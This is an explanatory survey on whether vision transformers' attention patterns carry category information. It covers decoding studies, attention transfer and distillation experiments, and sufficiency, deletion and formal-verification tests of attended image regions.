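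Attention heads don't always focus on separate objects. In an example from *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), every head of the original DINOv2 attended at least partly to a box behind some donuts. Several heads each focused on a donut only after training with an added objective, and a further objective produced a head that followed the box and avoided the donuts. This example shows where the heads attend, but it doesn't test whether the attention weights distinguish donuts from bagels.

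### Where category information builds up

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, looked for the category in the content of the patches. They compared every patch vector in every layer with the learned vectors for the classes, as the network itself does only with the final class token. If $k$ classes score higher than the correct one, out of $|C|$ classes in all, the patch's *identifiability* is

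$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

A patch scores 1 if "wren" ranks first among the 1,000 classes and 0.998 if it ranks third. This method needs no decoder because it uses the network's own class vectors.

Average identifiability rose from layer to layer. In the last layer of a Base-size model with 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first in 60.73% of all patches, 71.91% of those on the object and 56.24% of those around it. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, the correct class still ranked first in 38.68% of the remaining patches, so the network must also associate classes with their usual surroundings. A bright background patch may therefore contain information about the class even if it isn't one of the high-norm patches that store a summary of the image.

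They also set all attention weights between different patches to zero. The share of patches that ranked the correct class first dropped from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level. Patches therefore have to exchange information before they can indicate the class. But this doesn't mean that the attention weights differ between classes. A network that used the same weights for every photograph could still move information from a patch showing a bird's bill to one showing its wing, and removing that connection would reduce accuracy just as much.

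Vilas and colleagues then tested the attention steps and the feed-forward networks separately. For each, they measured how often the output favoured the correct class more than the input did, and they compared the vectors it can add to a patch with the class vectors. The feed-forward networks pushed strongly towards particular classes, mostly in the second-to-last layer. The attention steps pushed more weakly, but earlier and in more patches. The attention step includes the value vectors and the matrix that combines the heads, so this finding concerns the content that attention moves, not the attention pattern.

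### Heads for colour, shape and location

The same distinction is easy to miss when researchers describe a head as specialised. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They computed what each of the 64 heads in the last four layers adds to the final image vector, then looked for short descriptions of how this contribution varies between images. Their algorithm starts with 3,498 descriptions, picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output, removes that variation, and repeats.

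For one head in layer 22, the top descriptions were about colour, such as "Image with a red color". Another head's top descriptions were about shapes, including an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads had descriptions of textures, numbers of objects or locations, though some heads had no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues kept only 60 descriptions per head and replaced everything else with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet fell just from 75.25% to 72.77%, so the descriptions captured most of what the heads contribute.

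These roles describe the heads' outputs. Leaving out the final projection into the shared space, a head's output is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,W z_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the class token's weight on patch $i$, $z_i$ is the patch's vector and $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Imagine a colour head that always spreads its weight evenly over the bird, while $W$ keeps only the information about colour. Its output would distinguish a robin's red breast from a wren's brown one, but a decoder that had only the weights would learn nothing about colour. In the hue head that Yeh and colleagues described, by contrast, the weights themselves depend on colour. Both could reasonably be called colour heads, but only the second has an attention pattern that carries information about colour.

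*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied the same algorithm to six models and found the larger ones generally easier to interpret. It also analyses outputs. Some recent work on vision transformers avoids the attention weights. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes about 6,600 features, from colours and lines in early layers to objects in late ones, and bypasses the attention steps because they make the analysis too complicated. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) rebuild pictures from a network's patch vectors. For a Base-size CLIP model, those vectors contain 150,528 numbers per image, while an averaged attention map has only 196, so it is understandable that researchers look for categories in the vectors first.

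### Decoding from the weights alone

Few studies have directly tested whether a category can be decoded from attention weights. *Optimizing Vision Transformers with Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2024) comes close. It averages the class token's attention over all training images of a class and treats the result as typical of that class. The paper uses these averages to guide an image generator, but a decoder could use them to assign each new photograph to the class with the most similar average. However, the averages may not differ much between species. Attention to wrens photographed in many positions might well average out to the same central blob as attention to robins, like the blobs that Walmer and colleagues found in DINO.

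Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, trained decoders on attention maps alone. Their model was Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers written questions about images, and their 5,424 images showed coloured shapes, some joined by arrows. They averaged the maps over heads, trained a logistic regression for each of the 36 layers, and tested each one on a fifth of the data. The decoders predicted the number of shapes fairly well and detected shapes more reliably than colours, but they were close to chance on the direction of an arrow.

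This is some evidence that attention weights carry information about simple categories such as "triangle", but Geetha and colleagues report no controls with shuffled labels or an untrained network. For questions about a shape and colour together, such as whether there was a green square, the decoders were often right when the answer was yes and usually wrong when it was no. A decoder that mostly answers "yes" regardless of the map would produce the same pattern. There is also no control for outlines, which matters a lot here because a map that traces a triangle looks like a triangle. The colour results are more interesting in this respect, because an outline has no colour. But the colour is given in the question, so the decoder might only have to detect whether attention settled on one of the shapes.

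We still don't know how well a decoder could tell wrens from robins using the attention pattern. The most useful experiment would use a network trained on bird species, keep its attention heads separate, and compare the decoder with all three controls.

### Information without use

If attention patterns were independent of the category, no decoder, however powerful, could on average classify new photographs better than the best guess made without the patterns. A decoder that reliably does better therefore shows that the patterns carry information about the category, which is the first criterion for representation. Failure is weaker evidence that they carry none, because the decoder may be too simple or the researcher may have averaged away the differences between heads.

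The results for arrows show why the criterion of use remains open. Qwen3-VL-4B gave an arrow's direction correctly 92.1% of the time, although the decoders found almost no trace of it in the averaged attention maps. The decoders did comparatively well on which objects an arrow connected, but the model answered that question correctly only 51.2% of the time. Decoding success was therefore a poor guide to what the model could answer, although the comparison is rough because Geetha and colleagues split the harder questions into simpler ones for the decoders.

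Vilas and colleagues found a similar gap in the patch vectors. They trained a separate linear decoder for each patch position and layer, and in some layers these decoders identified the class more accurately than the network's own class vectors did. They then removed patches from the input in order of how well the decoders did on them, but this did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's answer. If decoding can mislead about the content of patches, it can probably mislead about attention weights too.

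In other systems, though, a pattern of selection does work as a signal. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied explanation methods in which one network selects parts of the input and a second predicts the answer from the selection. When the two train together, the first can encode the answer in its choice of parts. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how this could work for text. The first network would highlight words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another, and the second would use the positions instead of the words. The paper also reports that a classifier given only the highlighted positions predicted the models' decisions better than a baseline.

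A decoder would recover the category from these highlights, but it would also recover it from a head that only traces silhouettes. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to change the attention pattern while keeping the content the same and check whether the model's answer changes.

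## Testing whether copied attention patterns are enough to train another network

A decoder only extracts information from an attention pattern. In attention transfer, a second network has to use the pattern to classify photographs, so the experiment also tests whether the pattern is useful. But the second network may use the pattern differently than the first did.

### Copying and distilling

In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, the teacher was a "Large" MAE vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. The untrained student had the same architecture.

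In *Attention Copy*, both networks process the same photograph, and the student uses the teacher's attention weights in place of its own. With $t$ for teacher and $s$ for student, each head computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_tK_t^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V_s$$

If the teacher's class token puts 0.7 of its attention on a wren's bill in some head, the student's class token does the same. Since the student doesn't compute its own attention patterns, it needs the teacher for every new photograph, even after training.

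In *Attention Distillation*, the student computes its own attention weights, and training penalises it for departing from the teacher's. If some position gives position $j$ the weight $t_j$ in the teacher and $s_j$ in the student, the penalty is the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_j t_j \log s_j$$

which is smallest when the two sets of weights are equal. Suppose the teacher's weights on the bill, wing and twig are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The penalty is 1.00, and it would fall to 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A PyTorch version of the experiments, *attention transfer*, averages the penalty over heads and positions and adds up the results for the layers. Training then minimises

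$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$ is the total penalty. In the main experiment, $\lambda$ was 3 and the penalty covered only the first 18 layers, so the student could choose its own attention in the last six. The finished student works without the teacher.

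### Results on ImageNet and beyond

Li and colleagues compared both methods with training from scratch and with *fine-tuning*, which continues training the whole teacher on the labels. All the networks in this table learned from ImageNet's labels. The last four rows give their results on other sets of images.

| Test images | From scratch | Copying | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
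| ImageNet | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 72.4% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 51.9% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 38.0% | 43.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet-A (misleading photographs) | 32.0% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 56.5% |

On ImageNet, copying closed 78% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning, and distillation closed all of it. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation does better because the student can depart from the teacher's maps where they don't suit classification. Copying from a teacher that had already been fine-tuned gave 85.6% accuracy, which fits this explanation.

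The benefit depends on what the teacher has learned. When the teacher had random weights, copying its attention patterns gave 72.7% accuracy, about ten points below training from scratch. The benefit also depends on the patterns differing between photographs. When Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's patterns over many photographs and gave the student the same average every time, accuracy was 79.7%, also below training from scratch.

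The student doesn't seem to rebuild the teacher's features. Its intermediate vectors differed from the fine-tuned network's about as much as those of a network trained from scratch did. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned network raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two must make some different mistakes.

Fine-tuning beat both kinds of transfer on the other four test sets, so the teacher's features probably help with unfamiliar images in a way that its attention maps don't. Fine-tuning's lead was larger when teacher and student learned from different kinds of photographs. On three iNaturalist datasets, which label plants and animals by species, copying from the ImageNet teacher beat training from scratch by 7.5 to 19.4 points but fell 5.9 to 8.1 points short of fine-tuning. With a teacher pre-trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, copying reached only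 83.1% on ImageNet, almost the same as training from scratch, while fine-tuning that teacher reached 85.2%.

Copying attention patterns from MoCo-v3 gave 82.5%, half a point below training from scratch, while fine-tuning gave 84.0%. These results contradict Li and colleagues' claim that copying achieves most of the benefit for every pre-training method they tried.

### Twenty teachers

Qin and colleagues tested 20 teachers. They trained each student for 20 epochs (passes through the training photographs) and compared it with the same network trained for as long without a teacher. Seven of the 11 teacher families helped: DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM. The largest gain was 13.9 points, from copying a "Tiny" DeiT. The other four families hurt: DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2. The largest loss was 5.1 points, from copying a Base-size DINOv2 with registers. Distillation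 divided the families in the same way.

Such short training probably makes the gains look large. A "Small" network without a teacher reached only 63.1% after 20 epochs, so some of the gain may reflect faster learning. This could explain why copying from MoCo-v3 helped here, by 4.8 points at that size, but not in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Slow learning doesn't explain the failures, because students distilled from a Small DINOv2, with or without registers, were still behind after 100 epochs.

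All four failing families have components that the standard student lacks. Both kinds of DINOv2 use LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each attention step and feed-forward network by learned numbers. CLIP has an extra normalisation step before its first layer. BEiTv2 has LayerScale and a position bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the two patches' relative position.

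Adding these components to the students with random starting weights made transfer helpful for all four families. For the Small DINOv2, copying went from 3.2 points below the baseline to 13.7 above it, and distillation from 1.5 below to 10.2 above. Adding the same components to networks without a teacher lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points.

The added components may matter because they help students match the teacher's attention maps in later layers. When distilled from failing teachers, standard students matched the maps almost perfectly in the first nine layers but diverged sharply in the last three. Students with the added components matched them throughout.

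Qin and colleagues also tested other explanations:

- **The penalty.** They tried four formulas for the difference between the maps. Whichever they used, giving the penalty more weight helped students of successful teachers and hurt students of failing ones.
- **The teacher's pre-training.** CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from captioned images, but only SigLIP2 helped. Similarly, DINO helped and DINOv2 didn't, though both learned by self-distillation.
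- **The quality of the maps.** On a test of how well the final attention map locates objects, DeiT scored 51.6% and DINOv2 69.8%, yet DeiT was the better teacher.
- **The late layers alone.** Replacing the last three layers' maps with an earlier one removed the harm from copying DINOv2 but left a gain of only 0.8 points.

The pre-training comparisons rule out only single causes, so a combination of differences could still matter. Qin and colleagues propose a stricter test, pre-training pairs of teachers that differ only in these components, but they haven't run it.

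### What the second study copied

The two papers describe copying differently. Li and colleagues copy attention maps, as does the PyTorch code. Qin and colleagues write that their method "directly copies the teacher's attention projection weights", meaning the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and keeps them frozen. A student with these matrices would apply them to its own vectors, which differ from the teacher's, so its maps would generally differ too. But they later write that the student's maps under copying are the teacher's "by construction", which would be true only if they copied the maps. A follow-up by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, also describes both studies as copying maps.

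One result is hard to reconcile with the description of the student as receiving finished attention maps. When Qin and colleagues gave the student of BEiTv2 only LayerScale, copying left it 2.1 points below the baseline. When they also gave it the position bias, it scored 17.9 points above the baseline. A position bias changes the student's own attention scores, which a student that receives finished maps doesn't use. So either the student computed its attention from copied matrices, or the teacher's maps also changed between the two runs.

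The difference matters because copied matrices are only a rule for turning vectors into attention, and the rule may not work for the student's vectors. The main finding doesn't depend on copying, because distillation, which clearly uses the teacher's maps as its target in both papers, gave the same division of families and the same reversal.

### Categories or routes

These results offer good support for the view that attention patterns represent categories. The student learns its own features, so anything it gains from the teacher must come through the attention weights. It gains nothing from a single averaged set of maps, so the differences between photographs must matter. Copying only the last 15 of the 24 layers brought nearly the full benefit, and in those layers the pattern can depend on what the network has already recognised. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*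 (Pan et al., 2024) also found that many interactions between queries and keys are meaningful, such as those linking parts of the same object. A pattern that links a bill, a wing and a tail arguably contains some information about what birds are like.

A student that copies attention receives the teacher's maps for the test photographs too, about 15 million weights for each one, so it could use the pattern as a sign of the category. If wrens had a characteristic pattern, the student could learn to answer "wren" whenever it appeared. But a distilled student doesn't receive the teacher's maps during the test, and it was slightly more accurate, so the benefit of transfer doesn't depend on receiving them at that stage.

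The reply is that the patterns are useful because they route information well. The teacher gives the student a way to produce a pattern for each photograph, and nothing in this procedure identifies one pattern as the pattern for wrens. Even if the teacher linked bill, wing and tail the same way for all birds, the student would not have to discover which patches belong together. Routing also explains why averaged maps fail. The bird is in a different place in each photograph, so an average over many photographs no longer links the right patches, even if the teacher treats every species alike.

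Two results fit this reply well. The same MAE teacher helped students learn both ImageNet's classes and iNaturalist's species, although its training hadn't required it to distinguish either. Qin and colleagues also found that teachers trained on ImageNet's labels had little advantage. At the Small size, students gained 12.2 points by copying from DeiT, which had learned from those labels, compared with 11.9 from iBOT and 11.1 from DINO, which had not used them. If the patterns helped because they represented ImageNet's categories, we would expect a larger difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because networks can learn to separate many categories without labels.

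Other experiments suggest that much of what a teacher has learned is in its feed-forward networks. When Qin and colleagues started a student with DeiT's feed-forward weights and then trained all of it, accuracy rose by 11.7 points, compared with 5.7 points when they started it with DeiT's attention weights. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* reports results for students that use an attention formula without the softmax, which takes less computation. One such Base-size network reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet when it started from random weights, 75.6% with the teacher's attention weights and 80.2% with its feed-forward weights.

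That paper concludes that the feed-forward weights "carry the learned representation". The contrast is weaker evidence about attention patterns than it may seem, because the teacher learned its query and key matrices for a different formula, so they may not produce the same patterns in the student. Training the student to reproduce the outputs of the teacher's attention steps raised the 75.6% to 79.9%. But those outputs also depend on the teacher's value vectors, so the improvement can't be credited to the patterns alone.

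Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that language models still performed competitively when the query and key weights that determine attention were frozen at random values. Training could still change these models' attention by changing the vectors that the frozen matrices multiply. It can't change the attention that a student copies from a random teacher, which may be why that student did so badly. We would expect both results if the rest of a network can adapt to many ways of routing information, provided that they bring together patches or words that belong together.

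Routing can therefore explain the results even if no pattern represents wrens, though some patterns still might. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train one student with the teacher's attention maps and another with artificial maps that link the parts of a bird by the same rule for every species. If the second student distinguished wrens from robins equally well, the benefit wouldn't depend on differences between the teacher's patterns for the two species. If it did much worse, those differences might be helping, but the teacher's maps might also route information better in ways unrelated to species.

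## Testing whether the attended region is enough for the classification

Attention transfer measures how useful a pattern is to a second network. To learn more about the first network's own answer, a researcher can show that network only the patches it attended to. If the attention map for a photograph of a wren is brightest on the bill, the researcher keeps the bill patches, replaces everything else with grey, runs the network again and records the new probability of "wren". As before, the researcher should choose the layer and head in advance.

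### Measuring the drop in probability

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two scores for this kind of test. They wrote them for language models, but the scores work the same way for images. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$ for the whole photograph $x$, and $R$ is the attended region, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

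where $x_R$ is the photograph with only the region left and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the photograph without the region. Suppose the network gives "wren" a probability of 0.90 for the whole photograph, 0.84 for the bill alone and 0.75 for everything except the bill. The sufficiency score is 0.06 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.15. Both are drops, so a *low* sufficiency score means that the region is enough, while a high comprehensiveness score means that the network does worse without it.

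An attention map has no natural boundary between attended and unattended places, so the scores depend on where the researcher draws one. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and compare the result with that for randomly chosen words. On film reviews, the words selected by attention had a much better sufficiency score than random words (0.097 against 0.330, where lower is better). On a fact-checking task the two scores were the same (0.122), and on judging how two sentences were logically related, attention scored worse than random selection (0.583 against 0.487).

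In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) draw curves instead of choosing a boundary. For the *deletion* curve, they remove pixels in order of importance and plot the probability of the class against the fraction removed. If the probability of "wren" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 after a quarter of the pixels are removed, 0.1 after half and 0 after three quarters, the area under the curve is about 0.21. With a poor ordering, the probability might fall more slowly, to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and finally 0, and the area would be about 0.54. A smaller area therefore indicates a better ordering. For the *insertion* curve, they start with a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

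Petsiuk and colleagues prefer these curves to checking whether a map matches a human-drawn box around the object, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road.

The deletion and insertion curves can rank maps differently, so reporting only one score may favour one style of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real photograph, so its early steps test the network on images close to the photograph, while insertion starts far from it. Sharp maps tend to score better on deletion, while maps that spread over more of the image tend to score better on insertion because they add useful secondary information.

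### How the replacement can mislead the network

A photograph that is grey except for a bill is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the classification may reflect the grey as much as the bill. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network might classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. For insertion, they therefore start from a blurred photograph, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

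Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out parts of an image can itself seriously distort a model's classification. They blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and tested a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on them. Its predictions for a photograph of a flatworm included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". The predictions were wrong whether they had removed the most important squares, the least important ones or a random selection. With half of each photograph blacked out, predictions across the dataset shifted towards a few classes, such as mazes and crossword puzzles.

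Removing parts of an image can be a useless way to judge maps of which parts matter to a classifier. Jain and colleagues removed squares from photographs in the order given by four rankings of importance. One came from the ResNet-50 being tested, one from an identical network trained from a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and one was random. All four changed the ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own ranking from a random one.

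*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploits the same weakness. It gives a language model an extra step that detects incomplete texts and changes the model's behaviour only on those. On one task, the comprehensiveness score rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention and from 0.05 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words, while the model's performance on complete texts stayed the same. The scores can therefore depend heavily on how a model handles incomplete texts, which it may never receive in ordinary use.

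### Dropping patches or retraining

A vision transformer makes the replacement unnecessary. It processes a set of vectors, each with its own position code, so a researcher can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small vision transformer, its predicted class usually stayed the same or changed to a related one, even with large parts of the photograph missing. The four rankings also gave different results. Removing patches in the order of the transformer's own ranking changed its predictions fastest, while removing them in random order had little effect.

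Dropping patches doesn't work for convolutional networks, whose filters need an unbroken image. It also has two less obvious problems. The remaining patches keep their position codes, so if the attended patches trace the bird's outline, the network still receives the outline. Since attention weights add up to 1, the weight that went to the missing patches also moves to the others. If a head gave 0.7 to the bill, 0.2 to the wing and 0.1 to a twig, dropping the wing and the twig leaves the bill with all the weight. The network then classifies the bill with an attention pattern it didn't have for the whole photograph.

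The patches also have to go before the first layer, because later layers work with patches that have already exchanged information.

The other remedy is to retrain on incomplete images so that they become familiar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR replaces the pixels ranked most important in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall sharply.

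Removing 90% of the pixels at random shows what retraining changes. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on complete ImageNet photographs to 0.5%, while networks trained on the reduced images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so the ordinary network failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because each ranking and each degree of removal needs its own networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

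A more fundamental problem is that retraining produces a different network from the one whose answer needed explaining. Suppose the original network recognised wrens only by their bills. A new network trained on images without bills can learn to use the wings, so accuracy hardly falls even though the images no longer contain the evidence the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. Accuracy may also stay high because the shape of the removed area reveals the class, as in the mask experiments described earlier. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the method has a persistent bias involving blurry maps.

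Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 once with a random half of the squares missing from each image. The removal test could then separate that network's own ranking from the others. This takes one training run instead of dozens, but it explains the answers of the new network rather than the original. It is most useful to someone who can train the network this way from the start.

### Showing a transformer only its attended patches

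Dallain and colleagues come closest to this test in recent work on vision transformers. They showed DINO photographs one window at a time, in the order set by its attention. Each window was 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 patches, and the classifier received only the patches uncovered so far, from at most ten windows. They compared these windows with randomly placed ones. The attended windows gave higher accuracy even though they overlapped more and thus revealed less of the photograph, so the number of visible patches can't explain the result.

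Two other comparisons make it harder to draw conclusions about DINO's own basis for classification. In the first, which compared layers, windows chosen from the first layer's attention did worse than random ones, but accuracy rose sharply after the third layer, towards the last layer's level. Success in this test therefore doesn't single out the final attention pattern.

The second comparison used UNISAL, a separate model trained to predict where people look. DINO was only about 5 percentage points less accurate on windows chosen by UNISAL than on windows chosen by its own attention. UNISAL has no access to DINO's processing, so most of the advantage of attention-chosen windows over random ones probably comes from where the informative parts of photographs are. Even the remaining 5 points may not be specific to DINO, because its attention also chose the best crops for a ResNet-50. A study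 of what a classification is based on should compare attended regions with regions chosen by a separate model, as well as with random ones.

Dallain and colleagues also found that DINO classified more photographs correctly at least once during the ten steps than when it saw them whole. Some of this difference is probably luck, because ten attempts give more chances than one, and when DINO misclassified the whole photograph but was right during the steps, it was usually right at only a few of them. But parts of a photograph can also count against the right answer, in which case the sufficiency score is negative.

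### One photograph, several sufficient regions

A sufficient region can be much larger than it needs to be, since the whole photograph is always sufficient. Researchers therefore look for a *minimal sufficient region*, one that keeps the class above the chosen confidence while no smaller part of it does. A photograph can have many minimal regions of different sizes in different places. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from a *minimum* region, the smallest of all the minimal ones.

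Imagine a model that gives "wren" a probability of 0.95 when at least two of three parts are visible: the bill, the pale stripe above the eye and the tail. Otherwise the probability is 0.05. For a photograph that shows all three, the scores are:

| Region | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one part | 0.90 | 0 |
| Any two parts | 0 | 0.90 |
| All three parts | 0 | 0.90 |

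The three minimal sufficient regions are bill and stripe, bill and tail, and stripe and tail. Removing any one part doesn't change the classification, so someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though they are all the model uses.

An attention map that covers only the bill and the stripe gets the best possible scores on both measures, but so does a map that covers only the bill and the tail. Insertion and deletion can't distinguish the two maps either if the parts are the same size, because the probability changes when the second part appears or disappears, regardless of the order of the parts.

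Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for sufficient regions in real photographs. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of a convolutional network's original confidence when they blacked out or strongly blurred the rest. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten squares or fewer, roughly a fifth of the area. When they added squares in Grad-CAM's order instead of searching over combinations, ten squares were enough for only about half of the images.

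Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per image if the regions share no square, and about five if they may share one. These averages are hard to reconcile with a breakdown in the same paper, in which 79% of images had only one sufficient region when no overlap was allowed, which implies an average nearer 1.2 for regions that share no square. Even in the breakdown, 18% of images had at least two sufficient regions that shared no square, and at least 31% had two or more that shared at most one. The true numbers may be higher, because the search covered only some combinations and the researchers found more regions when they widened it.

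A user study also tested whether people understand a network better when they see several regions. Participants had to predict which of two partly covered photographs the network would classify with higher confidence. Those who saw a diagram showing several sufficient regions and the effect of removing each square answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average. Those who saw a single heat map averaged 5.3 or 5.4, close to the 5 expected from guessing.

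### Sufficient pixels that mean nothing to people

The regions in these experiments consisted of whole squares. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched pixel by pixel instead. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, to find a small set that still gave high confidence. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. To a person, the remaining pixels look like scattered coloured dots.

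With only 5% of the pixels in each test image, one network still classified 94.8% of the images correctly, compared with about 95.2% of complete ones. Four people got 19.2% of such images right. When the pixels were chosen at random, the network's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

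Carter and colleagues conclude that networks base their decisions on meaningless patterns, a fault they call "overinterpretation". There are good reasons to doubt that a network uses the pixel sets their search found when it classifies the complete photographs. A second network with the same architecture and training data, but a different random initialization, classified the first network's pixel sets with only 25.8% accuracy. The sets therefore depend on details of one network, and the search may have found whatever triggers that network against a blank background. On CIFAR-10, one network's pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the images because of how the search broke ties.

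Carter and colleagues reply that the patterns are real features of the images, because new networks trained only on such pixels reached about 95% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. But the original network had helped choose the pixels in the test images, so their arrangement may reveal its answer. New networks trained on randomly chosen pixels, whose arrangement can't reveal it, reached about 51%. That is five times the accuracy of guessing, so tiny fractions of an image contain real information about the class, though probably less than the 95% suggests.

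### Fixing the class for every possible filling

All of these tests fill the hidden area in one particular way. Researchers in formal verification use a stricter notion, in which a region $S$ is sufficient only if it fixes the class for every possible filling:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S: \quad \arg\max_k f_k(x') = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

In the two-of-three model, the bill and stripe together pass because no filling can remove either part. In a real network, the bill alone would almost certainly fail, because one possible filling produces a photograph of a robin with the wren's bill.

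*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker version that is easier to satisfy and to check, in which each pixel outside the region may change only by a small amount $\epsilon$. Boumazouza and colleagues use an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on pixel values that usually run from 0 to 1. With changes this small, the wren's wings would remain plainly visible. This version therefore guarantees that faint noise elsewhere can't change the answer as long as the bill stays the same, but not that the bill alone would produce the answer. If such noise over the whole photograph can't change the network's answer, the region can even be empty, because no pixel needs to stay fixed.

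Regions that pass when the rest of the image is filled in only one way usually fail even this weaker test. Bassan and colleagues tested the pixel sets found by the method that Carter and colleagues built on. Only 22% passed for handwritten digits, 6% for traffic signs and none for CIFAR-10.

To find a region that does pass, an algorithm starts with every pixel fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, a program called a verifier tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the class, and the pixel stays free if it succeeds. This requires a separate proof for every pixel, and the time each takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging similar neurons to make a smaller network. Its range of possible outputs always includes those of the original, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. This reduced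 the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

Boumazouza and colleagues release many pixels at once by calculating a limit on how much the whole group could change the scores. Checking pixels separately isn't enough, because in the two-of-three model either the bill or the stripe can be released safely, but not both. For one traffic-sign network, their method found regions of 322 pixels on average in 7.4 seconds, while the previous best method found regions of 338 pixels in 185 seconds. They also produced the first explanations of this kind for a small residual network on CIFAR-10.

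When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, as often happens with larger networks, the usual algorithm keeps that pixel in the region. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) show a handwritten digit for which this region covers much of the image. They suggest separating the undecided pixels from those for which the verifier found a change that alters the network's answer. For this digit, the second group was small and easy to interpret.

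The method works on networks with hundreds of thousands of non-linear units. A Base-size vision transformer has about 7 million in its feed-forward networks alone, and its attention steps are also non-linear. Methods like this would need to become much faster to prove anything about the wren's bill in such a network.

### From a sufficient region to the basis

If the network still classifies the photograph as a wren when the patches outside the attended region are dropped or filled in several different ways, and does better with that region than with regions chosen without reference to the network, then the attended region is enough for it to recognise the wren. This disproves any claim that the network needed another part of the photograph. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have needed the missing parts, or the alteration itself may have caused the error.

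Passing this test doesn't show that the network based its answer for the whole photograph on the region, since another region might have passed too. A high comprehensiveness score adds evidence, because it means the network does badly without the region. But in the two-of-three model, the bill and stripe get perfect scores on both measures even if the tail contributed just as much.

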